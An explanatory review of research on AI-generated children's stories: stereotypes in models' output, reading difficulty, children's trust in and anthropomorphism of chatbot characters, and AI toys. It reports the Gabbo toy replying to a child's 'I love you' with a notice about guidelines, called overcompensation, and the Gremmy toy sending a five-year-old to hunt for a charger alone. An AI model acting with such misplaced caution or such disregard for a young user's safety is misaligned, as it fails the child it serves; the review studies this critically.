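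A tester would need about 2,300 books from each app to reliably distinguish an app that gets 1% of its books wrong from one that gets 2% wrong. Reading them at three minutes a book would take 115 hours per app. Testers would probably have to use a model to grade most of the books, and have parents and child development specialists grade a sample to check the model's accuracy.

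## What do the stories teach by default, and are they any good?

Some stereotypes show up only across many stories. If nearly every bear, dog and rabbit is a "he", a parent or a judge who checks one book at a time would miss the pattern. Researchers look for such patterns by generating thousands of stories and counting how often they appear.

### Where the female animals went

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) at the University of Washington gave six language models a line in which an animal says it must go somewhere, and asked them to continue the story in up to three sentences. Using seven animals, four places and several levels of randomness, they generated 23,800 stories and checked which pronouns each one used for the animal.

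The animals were female in 2.2% of stories and male in 40.6%. In the other 57.2%, the model wrote "it" or repeated a noun such as "the bear". More than half of the female animals were cats. Bears were female in 8 of 3,400 stories.

People aren't even-handed either. About 1,300 readers of The Pudding, a data journalism site, had earlier completed almost the same line, and 13.4% of their animals were female. In 300 popular children's books that Walsh had also examined, most of the common animals were usually male, and frogs and wolves were each male more than 90% of the time, according to University of Washington (2026).

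| Who wrote the story | Neutral or no gender | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

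Finkley and colleagues suspect that AI companies try to prevent stereotypes by training their models not to state a gender unless the request gives one. They argue that this has mostly removed female characters and left male ones in place. The fairest comparison uses only stories set at a river, the one place the human volunteers wrote about. There the models' share of male animals was about a fifth lower than people's (31.6%), but their share of female animals was about four-fifths lower (2.8%). If neutral wording had replaced male and female animals equally, both shares would have fallen by the same proportion.

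The differences between models complicate this argument. OLMo 3 used neutral wording the most, yet when it did give an animal a gender, it made it female nearly as often as people did. GPT-5.1 used neutral wording the least and hardly ever made an animal female. So neutral wording can hide a male bias, but it doesn't seem to be the cause. Most of the companies don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to be sure.

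The researchers want models to assign genders more evenly instead of avoiding them. A story app could do this with current models by having its own code choose the bear's gender at random and add it to the instructions.

### Stories for daughters and stories for sons

Parents often state a gender when they ask for a story, usually the child's. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words, changing only the storyteller, the family's country of origin and whether the child was a daughter or a son. They analysed 62,873 stories using psychologists' word lists for agency (acting and achieving) and communion (warmth and relationships).

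Stories for sons had more agency words than stories for daughters (34.9 per thousand against 32.1) and fewer communion words (46.0 against 49.3). Each difference comes to about half a word in a 150-word story, which no parent would notice. But in all 15 models that produced enough usable stories, the balance between the two kinds of words leaned more toward agency in stories for sons.

Word counts can mislead, so three people also compared 50 pairs of stories. Their judgments matched the counts fairly well for warmth but hardly at all for agency. The evidence that girls get warmer stories is therefore better than that for boys getting more active heroes. Muthukumarana and colleagues did not compare the models with human authors.

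An earlier study, *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), found a larger difference by looking at how stories describe the main character. Across 5,531 bedtime stories from three models, descriptions of the character's appearance were 55% more common when the child was a girl than when the child was a boy. The stories scored an average of 0.06 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, so an ordinary filter would have let nearly all of them through.

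### Deserts, small towns and pale skin

Rooein and colleagues also varied the parent's nationality, ethnicity and religion. Stories for non-Western children focused much more on heritage, tradition and family. The stories took place in a desert 76% of the time when the parent was Middle Eastern and 61% of the time when the parent was Egyptian, although most Egyptians live near the Nile. When the parent was white, 74% of the stories had a magical setting.

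A father who mentions that he is Egyptian presumably wants that to affect the story, and the model has little other information to use. This becomes a problem when his daughter keeps getting stories about deserts and ancestors while other children get enchanted forests.

AI-generated stories may vary less in plot than in setting. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, though not specifically for children. The national symbols changed from country to country, but the plot rarely did. In the usual plot, someone lives in or returns to a small town and solves a minor problem by reconnecting with tradition and organising a community event.

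A developer who checks for stereotypes only in English may miss some in other languages. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used three small models to generate about 350,000 children's stories in eight languages. Stories from one model, Qwen 3, had similar gender patterns in most of the languages. But the patterns in Llama 3.1's English stories had little in common with those in several other languages, and sometimes ran the opposite way.

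AI image tools can also default to light-skinned characters. Laura Holmes, who complained about nudity in Gemini Storybook, also found that it drew fair-skinned children unless she asked for something else, according to Publishers Weekly's *Google Launches Personalized Gemini Storybook App to Industry Concern* (2025). *What If AI Carried Her Imagination?* (Li, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a storytelling programme in Pittsburgh in early 2025 with ten Black girls aged 10 to 12. Nearly all the girls who made human characters got white or light-skinned ones at first, and one girl asked for "darker skin" more than six times without success.

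Another girl asked for a 14-year-old rock star with "light skin", which in Black communities commonly means a lighter-skinned Black person, and got a white girl. Asking for "a light chocolate skin" fixed the picture, but when she asked to see the whole body, the character turned white again. In a ten-page picture book, a parent could correct this error on page one and see it return on page two, unless the app repeats the child's skin colour in every picture description.

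Ten girls are a small group, but a larger test of newer image models had a similar result. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that more than 96% of the people two image models drew from neutral descriptions were classified as white, though the test did not use storybook art. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago reports that printed children's books also lean towards lighter skin and male characters, so the models have probably learned some of this from human work.

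### What families made of Let's Story

Most of these studies did not have children read the stories. Ratner and colleagues watched families use Let's Story, the closed-menu feature in Kinder's Applaydu app, before its launch. Five French-speaking parent-child pairs took part in Paris in January 2024, and six English-speaking pairs joined online that June. The children were aged three to nine.

In Paris, parents liked the mix of play and reading, but several found the stories too long, too dense and hard to remember. Some suspected the French had been translated from English. The synthetic voice sounded flat, and one child asked, "Did a robot write that?" Children also noticed when the pictures didn't match the text.

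The developers then revised the stories and pictures and added questions at the beginning, middle and end for parents to discuss with their child. In the second round, parents welcomed the questions, which led to fuller conversations. They still thought the stories had too little humour and drama and were worse than books written by people. Some pictures still left out the main event or showed the wrong objects, which matters most for children who can't read yet. Several children could not say what had happened in their story.

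Ratner and colleagues conclude that such stories should supplement human-written books in early education, not replace them. The Oxford team had helped to design the product with its makers, Gameloft and Ferrero, so the team's criticisms are more credible than its praise. Eleven pairs is a very small sample, and nobody asked the same children to retell a human-written story, which some three-year-olds would also find hard. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so the complaints about clumsy prose and mismatched pictures may be out of date.

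The benefit of the questions is easier to believe, because other research has found that children learn more from digital media when a parent joins in. But the questions don't require a story written by AI. *Characterizing LLM-Empowered Personalized Story-Reading and Interaction for Children* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes StoryMate, a research tool that uses a language model to talk with a child about a book from its library or one the family has uploaded. Some parents interviewed for the project hoped these conversations would add facts, such as whether a snake is poisonous, while others preferred to leave children to their own thoughts.

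### Writing simply enough for a beginner

The complaint about difficulty is the easiest to quantify. *Children's English Reading Story Generation via Supervised Fine-Tuning of Compact LLMs* (Shen, Gilda and colleagues, May 2026) describes an attempt to train small models to write for American children from kindergarten to second grade, aged about 5 to 8. Small models are cheap enough for a school to run on its own computers.

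The researchers measured difficulty with the Spache formula, which gives an approximate US school grade:

difficulty = 0.141 × average words per sentence + 0.086 × percentage of unfamiliar words + 0.839

A story with eight words per sentence and 5% unfamiliar words scores about 2.4, or second-grade level. The training material was 2,580 stories that two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, had written for the 129 lessons of a phonics course. In the most successful version, stories that did well on five automatic measures, including difficulty and toxicity, counted for more in training. Each small model then wrote 1,290 new stories:

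| Model | Average difficulty | Average toxicity (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 3.31 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no extra training | 2.54 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Granite 3.3 8B, trained | 2.56 | 0.02 |
| Apertus 8B, trained | 2.34 | 0.02 |

All three small models wrote more simply than GPT-4o, but their stories were still too complex for most five- and six-year-olds. Five or fewer stories in each set of 1,290 contained remarks such as "you're too fat". The rate is low, but at five per set, a class of 26 children who each read one story a day would come across one about every ten days.

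The comparison is biased towards the small models. The researchers used the same lessons to train and test them, and rewarded them in training on the same measures used in the test. GPT-4o got no examples to follow. No teacher or child judged the stories. Many stories repeated the same elements, such as Sam, Pam, pigs and a farm.

A readable story can also be unsuitable in ways that neither measure detects. Shen and colleagues print one story as a good example because of its short sentences and clear sequence of events. In it, two children take a bus downtown without a parent, accept a map from a man, and hand a banana to a monkey at the zoo. They tell their mother about the monkey when they get home.

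### Do these stories push out better books?

Many children's authors object to using AI to make children's stories at all. The Society of Children's Book Writers and Illustrators (SCBWI) argues that children deserve books by people, whose own experience makes a book matter to a child. It also says that AI companies trained their models on its members' work without credit or payment. SCBWI's *Generative AI Policy* (2023), as updated in September 2026, requires members who submit work to its awards and events to confirm that they used no generative AI.

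The author Martha Brockenbrough told Publishers Weekly that public libraries already lend carefully made books for free. The technology journalist Joseph Foley worried that children who star in every story will share fewer stories with one another.

Authors have a financial interest here, but the Oxford parents, who had none, largely agreed with them about quality. There is much less evidence that AI stories displace better books. If a child would otherwise have watched a cartoon that night, an AI story displaces no book. Displacement is clearer with presents, because a personalised book may well take the place of another book. Sarwar (2026) complains in *AI slop stories are spoiling the childhood* that older relatives now give such books to young children. The blogger lcamtuf (2026), who had listed about 220 AI-generated children's books and found them all alike, points out in *AI children's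 books, body horror edition* that the buyer is often not the reader.

The best reply is that publishers don't serve every child. A family that speaks a less common language may find few picture books in it, and the nearest library may have none. Let's Story now works in 19 languages, and families in the Oxford tests valued hearing stories in their own language. Boukhalfa, Mani and Said Chikh are adapting models to write children's stories in Arabic, and experts are assessing how well the stories fit the culture (*Crafting Culturally Aligned Narratives*).

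Models often write worst in the languages with the fewest books. Even in French, which has plenty, parents thought the stories sounded translated. A parent who speaks the language well can correct the text before reading it aloud, but a child listening alone hears the mistakes uncorrected.

Some children also need a story that no publisher would print, because it suits only them. LCPS's *Sharing Routines Through Auto-Generated Storybooks*, from a school district in Virginia, shows how to use Gemini Storybook for stories about daily routines. Its example follows Fitz, a young ferret, through his morning. A child who finds mornings difficult could have a version with their own breakfast and their own bus. Here, literary quality matters less than getting the details right, and Storybook got a detail wrong in Fitz's story. The text says that his mother had left his breakfast on the table, but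 the picture shows her serving it to him.

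## Do children think an AI character has a mind, and do they believe it?

Suppose Mia chats with Bruno the bear, an AI character, who tells her that he misses her while she is at school and, incorrectly, that spiders are insects. If she thinks Bruno can miss her, she is anthropomorphizing him, which means attributing human qualities, such as feelings or knowledge, to something that is not human. Whether she believes his claim about spiders depends on how much she trusts him.

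Children can think that something has feelings without relying on it for information, and the reverse. A child may be sure that her teddy gets lonely but not ask it how to spell "elephant", and she may trust a calculator without thinking it has feelings. A safeguard that addresses one of these beliefs may therefore do nothing about the other. Reminding a child that an AI character is a computer program might stop her worrying about it, but she could still believe what it tells her about spiders, especially if she thinks computers know everything.

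### Two kinds of test

Researchers mostly find out what children attribute to a character by asking them. The Attribution of Mental States questionnaire has 25 yes-or-no questions in five groups: perceiving (such as seeing and hearing), feeling, wanting, imagining, and knowing and learning. An interviewer shows the child a picture of the character and reads the questions aloud. Each "yes" earns a point, giving the character a score from 0 to 5 in each group. The interviewer then asks the same questions about a person, for comparison.

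Young children tend to say "yes" to adults, which can raise all the scores. Some "yes" answers are also reasonable, since a chatbot with a microphone does hear, in a sense, and an adult might agree that it knows things. A "yes" to the questions about feelings is a better sign that a child sees the character as something like a person.

Psychologists study children's trust with the selective-trust experiment, which measures which of two informants a child believes. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the classic version. The child first watches two informants name familiar objects. One is always right, and the other makes mistakes, such as calling a ball a shoe. The informants then give different names, such as "modi" and "toma", to an object the child has never seen. The child can't know which name is right, so the one she chooses shows whom she believes.

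A child who is guessing will side with the accurate informant half the time. With four new objects, she will do so all four times in 1 case in 16, so researchers look at the average for a group rather than at one child. From about age four, children reliably favour the informant who was right before.

### Telling stories with Fluffo

In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) used the questionnaire with 23 children aged 5 and 6 who had just made up stories with a chatbot. The chatbot, Fluffo, was an animated red panda that ran on GPT-4 and supposedly lived in the nearby mountains. It greeted each child by name, asked questions and worked the child's ideas into the story. A researcher checked every reply before the software spoke it.

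Each child drew a picture with a parent and then told stories about it in three sessions of up to ten minutes: with Fluffo, with the parent, and with both. Half an hour of storytelling at most therefore lies behind these average scores:

| What the child said it could do | Chatbot | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Know and learn | 4.44 | 4.85 |
| See, hear and otherwise perceive | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Imagine, pretend and joke | 3.71 | 4.57 |
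| Feel | 3.57 | 4.86 |

The team left out the questions about wanting because more than half the children did not answer all of them. In the other four groups of questions, the parent scored significantly higher than Fluffo, so the children did not confuse Fluffo with a person. But the gap was only 0.41 points for knowing and learning, compared with 1.29 for feeling. These children thought Fluffo was nearly as capable of knowing things as Mum or Dad, and perhaps that it knew nearly as much.

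Of the 19 children who named a favourite session, eight chose Fluffo alone, seven chose Fluffo with the parent, and four chose the parent alone. Novelty may explain much of Fluffo's popularity, since the children could talk to their parents any day but not to a talking panda. The researchers also asked 20 children whom they would like to tell a story with next time. Thirteen wanted their parent there, ten of them with Fluffo and three without. Six wanted only Fluffo, and one didn't know.

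Kim and colleagues expected children who saw more of a mind in Fluffo to talk with it more and to prefer it as a partner. They found neither, but the study had so few children that it could have missed any link that wasn't strong. Conversations with a parent also had over four times as many turns as those with Fluffo in the same amount of time. Fluffo's long replies, and the wait while a researcher checked them, probably explain some of the difference.

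During the stories, the children wore a cap that shines near-infrared light through the scalp to measure blood oxygen, a rough guide to which parts of the brain are active. The researchers focused on the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain that people use when they think about what someone else knows or intends. Children who said Fluffo could see and hear had more activity on the right side of this area when they were alone with Fluffo (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match). When the parent was there too, the same children had less activity (−0.66). When the children were with only the parent, activity in this area was not linked to what they said about Fluffo.

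Kim and colleagues suggest that a child who thinks the panda is watching works harder to guess what it has in mind, and that a parent takes over some of that work. This is plausible, but the two correlations are less independent than they look. The team measured each child's activity against that child's average over all three sessions, so a child who was above average in one session had to be below it in another. The result passed a correction for multiple tests and held up when the team adjusted for age and sex. But the sample was only 18 children, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

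The joint session also always came last. By then the children had spent up to ten minutes with Fluffo, so familiarity alone might have calmed them. An experiment that varied the order of the sessions could separate the two explanations.

Children with more activity in this area when alone with Fluffo said they felt more scared (a correlation of 0.59), which is the finding most likely to worry parents. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of links they tested. They asked about mood only once, after all three sessions. The average "scared" rating was 1.27, and the lowest anyone gave was 1. The published average and spread imply that 18 of the 22 children who answered gave a 1, so the link depends on four children at most. It is a good reason for a larger study to ask about fear after each session, but it isn't evidence that chatbots frighten five-year-olds.

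All 23 children were white, 19 of their parents had at least a bachelor's degree, and the families came from a university's pool of volunteers. The study had no plainer chatbot for comparison, so it can't show whether Fluffo's face, voice or friendly manner produced the high scores.

### Knowing that it is a machine

Older children who only watched an AI at work attributed less of a mind to it. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) showed 37 children aged 6 to 10 a "SmartBot" that wrote a short story and made a picture of a dog when an experimenter typed a request. Only 5% said it was alive and 22% said it had feelings, but 49% said it could think for itself and 51% said it could choose to do things.

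The children also answered the same questions about Ms. Shelby, a human teacher in the researchers' story. They gave her and the SmartBot almost equal scores for agency, meaning things like thinking and deciding (0.46 and 0.43 out of 1). For experience, which covered being alive, having feelings, having friends and being able to take offence, Ms. Shelby scored 0.54 and the SmartBot 0.26. Her experience score is strangely low for a human, perhaps because the children treated her as a made-up character. That makes the comparison hard to rely on, although the children agreed almost unanimously that the SmartBot wasn't alive.

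The lower figure for feelings could be due to the children's age or to the character. Fluffo had a face and knew the child's name, while the SmartBot was a text box. Nobody has tested both characters on the same children.

Children can know that something is a machine and still treat it socially. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of under-18s and found this combination in eight of them. A child might explain that people programmed the chatbot and then ask whether it is happy. When a chatbot went silent, some children said it was hungry, tired, scared or dead. Jayathilake and Ma describe this as a willing suspension of disbelief, not confusion about what is real.

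That seems right for a nine-year-old playing along, but there is less evidence that it holds for a four-year-old. The review found that only children of about seven and over recognised a chatbot's stated limits, such as "As an AI language model". The youngest users may therefore be the least likely to understand a written or spoken disclaimer.

A cartoon appearance doesn't seem to help much either. Ten of the studies used characters that were plainly not human, including an emu, a tree, a lagoon and several cartoon cats, and children still treated them as having minds. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that conversation alone is enough to cause this. Many of these characters also had voices, faces or movements, so the studies don't isolate the effect of conversation, but they suggest that replacing a human face with a bear's changes little. Design rules are probably better aimed at how a character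 talks than at how it looks.

### Whom children believed in the robot experiments

Most experiments on trust predate today's chatbots and used robots with prepared lines. In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, Li and Yow (2024) tested 120 children aged 3 to 5 in Singapore in 2017 and 2018. They changed the classic method so that each child met only one informant, either a woman or a small humanoid robot, NAO. The informant named familiar objects, either correctly or incorrectly, then named new ones. The researchers recorded whether the child accepted those new names.

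*Kids' Trust in Robots vs Humans*, from Neuroscience News, describes a study in which children of all ages trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate person. Children over about four and a half also distrusted an inaccurate robot and an inaccurate person equally, but younger children were more forgiving of the person. The woman who acted as the human informant copied the robot's movements to keep the comparison fair, and a separate experimenter asked the questions so that children would not feel they had to agree with the informant.

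Another experiment seems at first to contradict this. *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study by Rebecca Stower, Arvid Kappas and Kristyn Sommer of 111 children aged 3 to 6, who watched videos at home with a parent's help. Each child saw a robot and a person together, and either both were reliable or only one was. When only one had been right, children generally believed that one. When both had been right, they more often chose the robot. The youngest favoured the robot most, while older children leaned more towards the person.

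Younger children were harder on the robot in Singapore but fonder of it in the videos. However, the experiments tested different situations. Li and Yow found the younger children's bias against robots only when the informant had made mistakes, and Stower's team never paired two informants who were both wrong. A three-year-old might like a robot that gets things right but quickly give up on it when it makes mistakes. The videos may also have made the robot seem more novel, a limitation that Dolan mentions.

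Stower's team also asked whom the children would like as a friend or teacher, and whom they would tell a secret. They tended to choose the robot, particularly when it had been the reliable one. Here trust and attribution did go together, and naming objects correctly was apparently enough to make a robot seem trustworthy with a secret.

Children may also trust a character more if they think it has a mind. In *The Minds That Matter*, experimenters described humanoid robots to children as having a mind, a heart or a body, each standing for a different set of mental abilities. Children rated all three as better sources of information and better social partners than a robot described as having none of these. If this carries over to chatbots, a character that talks about its feelings might also seem somewhat more reliable on facts, though the children in this research judged pictures and descriptions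 rather than holding conversations.

### What is different about a chatbot

Reassuringly, the robot experiments show that by four or five, children notice when an informant gets things wrong. But the informants made mistakes the children could recognise, such as calling a ball a book. A language model rarely gets such an easy word wrong. Its mistakes are more often about things the child doesn't know, and it makes them in the same confident voice as its correct answers. If Mia doesn't know that spiders aren't insects, she has no reason to doubt Bruno when he says they are.

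Children seem to have some sense of when to trust a chatbot. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that children found it easier to judge a chatbot when they already knew something about the topic. They also trusted a chatbot more if they could test it, if it used sources they could check, and if it gave the same correct answer each time they asked the same question. These standards are sensible, but a story character would fail the consistency standard by design because language models vary their wording, and a child too young to read can't check a source.

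Studies of language-model characters have mostly asked children for their opinions instead of repeating the selective-trust experiment. In Langer and colleagues' study, only 22% of the children said the SmartBot always gives correct information. This suggests healthy doubt, though it is easier for children to say that a machine can be wrong than to notice when it is.

The same children were poor at recognizing the SmartBot's work. Langer and colleagues showed them 128 short texts and pictures and asked whether the SmartBot or Ms. Shelby had made each one. The children were right 49% of the time, which is no better than guessing, while adults were right 59% of the time. The children tended to credit Ms. Shelby with the SmartBot's work, even though the researchers had told them that she had made exactly half of the items. Children who used more devices at home did worse, but the sample was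 small, so this finding needs to be replicated.

The texts and pictures came from older models, so newer output is presumably even harder to spot. For a child who is careful about machines, that caution helps only if she knows a machine is talking. This is fairly obvious with a character like Fluffo but may not be with an AI bedtime story in a parent's voice.

Trust also depends on the subject. Lauren Girouard and Judith Danovitch have studied children's trust in voice assistants and Google search for several years. As Murugavel and Girouard, in *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, summarise that research, children often prefer such technology to people as a source of answers. Murugavel and Girouard then asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather ask about their own health, offering two choices at a time:

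| Choice | Preferred | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor or chatbot | Doctor | 98% |
| Doctor or grown-up | Doctor | 96% |
| Grown-up or chatbot | Grown-up | 60% |

Children evidently don't believe chatbots about everything, and they respect expertise. Some explained that a chatbot may be fast and accurate but can't experience things or empathise. Even so, two in five said they would ask the chatbot about their own body before asking an ordinary adult. The question was hypothetical and did not test whether the children would act on a chatbot's wrong answer.

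### Characters that helped children learn

A child can learn from a character only if she believes some of what it tells her, so trust can help as well as harm. The best evidence of a benefit comes from Ying Xu, an education researcher at Harvard, and her collaborators.

In the experiment that Xu, Aubele and Vigil (2022), in *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement*, report, 117 children aged 3 to 6 listened to a storybook. Either an adult or a voice-only agent, similar to a smart speaker, read it. Half the children in each group just listened, while the others also answered questions along the way and got feedback. These are the average scores on a comprehension test afterwards, in which the best child got 20:

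| Who read the story | With questions and feedback | Story only |
|---|---|---|
| Voice agent | 11.6 | 8.7 |
| Adult | 11.2 | 9.9 |

Conversation raised scores by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, after the researchers adjusted for differences between the children. They found no significant difference between the agent and the adult. With about 30 children in each group, the study could have missed a fairly large difference, so it is reasonable to say that the agent was about as good as an adult, but not that the two were equal.

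Children whose agent read without asking them questions had the lowest average and were the least engaged. Audiobook mode in story apps works in much the same way, so it may have similar results.

A television study had a similar result. In *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Children's Science Learning from Television Shows*, Xu, He and colleagues worked with the American broadcaster PBS KIDS on two episodes of *Elinor Wonders Why*, a science cartoon. They randomly assigned 246 children, mostly aged 4 to 7 and nearly all Hispanic, to one of three versions. In the first, Elinor asked questions and responded to the children's answers. In the second, she asked the same questions but gave a stock reply after a pause, as Dora does in *Dora the Explorer*. The third was the ordinary broadcast.

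On a science test worth 45 points, children averaged 28.4 with the responsive Elinor, 26.9 with stock replies and 25.1 with the ordinary broadcast. After adjustment, the responsive group scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the broadcast group and 0.16 higher than the stock-reply group. So about half the benefit came from asking children questions at all, which doesn't require AI. The advantage over stock replies was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers included four previously excluded children with unusually low scores.

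Children did answer more often when Elinor was responsive. They answered 78% of her first questions, compared with 69% when she gave stock replies, and they became more willing to answer as the episode went on.

These gains don't rule out misplaced trust, because Elinor could not make anything up. Her software turned the child's speech into text, sorted the answer into one of several prepared categories and gave the feedback for that category. PBS KIDS' science advisers had vetted the questions and feedback. The storybook experiment, from 2019, predates chatbots like ChatGPT and also used questions and feedback designed by its researchers. A child who learned from Elinor why streamlined cars go faster would probably have learned a wrong explanation just as readily.

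The evidence therefore favours characters that ask good questions about a known story and give answers that an adult has checked. There is much less evidence about characters that generate every line afresh. A developer could get much of the benefit by using a language model to interpret what the child says while limiting the character's factual answers to an approved list.

Some children may also gain less than others. In *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 148 children from less well-off families in Beijing. The chatbot gave support comparable to a human partner's, but the gains in comprehension were for children who already had stronger language skills. This pattern would have been hard to detect in Xu's storybook experiment, because half the children had vocabulary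 scores at or above about the 83rd percentile. If the Beijing result holds elsewhere, a talking character may be least helpful to children who have nobody to read with them.

A parent can ask the same questions. Xu, He and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Strouse's team trained parents to talk with preschoolers during word-learning videos. Children learned most when the parents corrected their answers, less when the parents gave only general replies, and least with no conversation. A parent can also correct the character. If Bruno says that spiders are insects, a father can say "Actually, Bruno's got that wrong", so Mia can learn that spiders aren't insects and that Bruno makes mistakes.

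There is hardly any direct evidence on this three-way arrangement with a language-model character. Kim and colleagues recommend it, and the children in their study seemed to like it. Their results are consistent with that recommendation, but because the sessions ran in a fixed order, they can't show that the parent made the difference.

### What is known at each age

Three- and four-year-olds notice whether an informant is accurate, but who is speaking also matters to them. In *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026) found that three-year-olds hesitated to side with a competent robot over an incompetent person. Almost all of this evidence concerns robots and voice agents. University of Cambridge researchers have observed young children with an AI toy, but Jayathilake and Ma found few studies of language-model chatbots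 with children under six, who get the most bedtime stories.

**At five and six**, children give accuracy more weight than younger children do. The five-year-olds in Goldman and colleagues' research sided with accurate robots even when the robots showed little sign of having a mind. But if the 23 families in Kim and colleagues' study are typical, children this age may also think a friendly chatbot knows nearly as much as a parent. They can learn from a well-designed character. They are probably also easy to mislead on subjects they know nothing about, though no experiment has tested this with a generated story.

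Most children aged seven to ten say that an AI isn't alive, and many doubt that it has feelings or is always right. About half still think it makes its own choices. *Minds of Machines* reports that younger children generally attribute more of a mind to technology than older ones do. Langer and colleagues found no such decline between ages 6 and 10, but their sample of 37 children was too small to rule one out.

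**Eleven and over.** Older children can explain what a chatbot lacks and still get attached to one. Jayathilake and Ma found romantic attachment to chatbots, and deliberate cruelty towards them, only among teenagers. Both findings come from a single study, so the pattern may reflect whom the researchers recruited more than when such behaviour begins.

These findings come from studies with different children, characters and questions, so they can't be combined to show how a child changes with age. Nearly all the experiments lasted an hour or less, or a few sessions at most. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*, say there is little data on what happens when children start forming relationships with AI. Nobody has measured whether a child who talks to Bruno every night from age four to age seven stops thinking that he misses her,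 or gets better at noticing when he is wrong.

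## How should an AI character behave towards a child?

Bruno's developers have to decide what he says when Mia tells him she loves him, although nobody knows how years of talking to him would affect her. Researchers at the University of Cambridge recorded how one toy on sale responded when a child said this to it.

### Fourteen children and a toy called Gabbo

Gabbo is a screen-free soft toy, made by Curio Interactive, that uses generative AI to hold a conversation. Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson published a study of it in March 2026. According to University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, they filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo at children's centres in London, then interviewed each child and a parent. They also surveyed people who work with under-fives, and held focus groups and workshops with such workers and 19 leaders of children's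 charities. The project concentrated on disadvantaged areas. The researchers kept the study small to watch the play closely, so it can show what goes wrong but not how often.

Gabbo was bad at pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it answered "I can't open the present" and changed the subject. It also mistook parents' voices for the child's, and several children became visibly frustrated when it didn't seem to be listening.

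When a three-year-old told the AI toy Gabbo "I'm sad", it replied, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going." Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* (2026) explains that the toy had misheard the words as "you're sad", which partly explains the reply. Even excellent rules for responding to sadness won't help if the speech software mishears the child. Having the toy ask "Did you say you're sad?" would be a simple precaution.

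A five-year-old who said "I love you" to Gabbo got "a friendly reminder" to make sure that "interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". Somebody had presumably tried to stop the toy from encouraging attachment, but the reply reads like a notice to an adult customer. Gibson called it perhaps "an instance of overcompensation". The child could easily have concluded that she had done something wrong.

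The evidence of benefits is weaker. Most parents and educators felt that AI toys could help children's communication, and some parents were keen on their learning potential, but these were expectations, not measured gains in language.

Goodacre and Gibson want regulators to limit how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them. They also recommend safety labels, clearer privacy policies, and testing with children and safeguarding specialists before a toy goes on sale. *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide*, from the Childhood Trust, the charity that supported the research, adds that companies supplying language models should give access only to toy makers who can show ethical design. The advice to parents is to keep the toy in a shared room and join in.

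### Friends and feelings

The children in London hugged and kissed Gabbo, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Goodacre stressed that this might just be vivid imagination. Children have always loved teddies and television characters, and most children turn out fine.

Shah and Murphy-Reuter accept the history but point out that a teddy doesn't answer, remember or praise. One of them watched two children, aged 5 and 6, adopt an AI soft toy they called Gremmy. They tied a bow round its ear and put it to bed beside the other animals, as they might have with any toy. When the battery ran out, Gremmy told the five-year-old to find a charger. He began searching the house, and the toy never suggested that he ask an adult.

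A child playing with an ordinary teddy makes up both sides of the friendship. If the teddy misses her, that is because she decided he does, and she can change her mind. With an AI character like Bruno, a company's software produces his side of the friendship. That seems a better reason for caution than attachment itself, since few people mind a child being attached to a stuffed toy.

*Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten American parents about an imagined chatbot that could join in make-believe. Nine feared that it could weaken a child's relationships with people, especially if the child became attached to it. One pointed out that children grow out of dolls and worried that they "would not grow out of this". But six thought AI could enrich play as an object or a partner, and seven thought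 it could relieve tired parents. Some said they found pretending with a small child exhausting, and most of those who wanted a break thought the chatbot would be better than more screen time.

Five of the ten parents opposed their children using it, three wanted to play alongside, and two wanted to know much more about how it worked. They were reacting only to a description and two storyboards. Nine had a graduate or professional degree and seven had household incomes of at least $150,000, so families with less money or less free time might judge the trade-off differently.

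One parent suggested that a role-playing character could be sad if it got hurt in the adventure, but should not seem depressed in a way that took the child out of the game. A developer could turn this into a rule that Bruno may have feelings about the story but not about Mia. Bruno could say "My boat sank and I'm sad," but not "I'm sad when you're at school," which makes a six-year-old responsible for the bear's feelings.

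Friendship is harder because friends appear in nearly every children's story. Bruno can be the hedgehog's best friend without telling Mia that he is her best friend too. *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?* describes a similar view among early-years workers, who thought AI toys might have a role in language and communication but that friendship was not an appropriate role.
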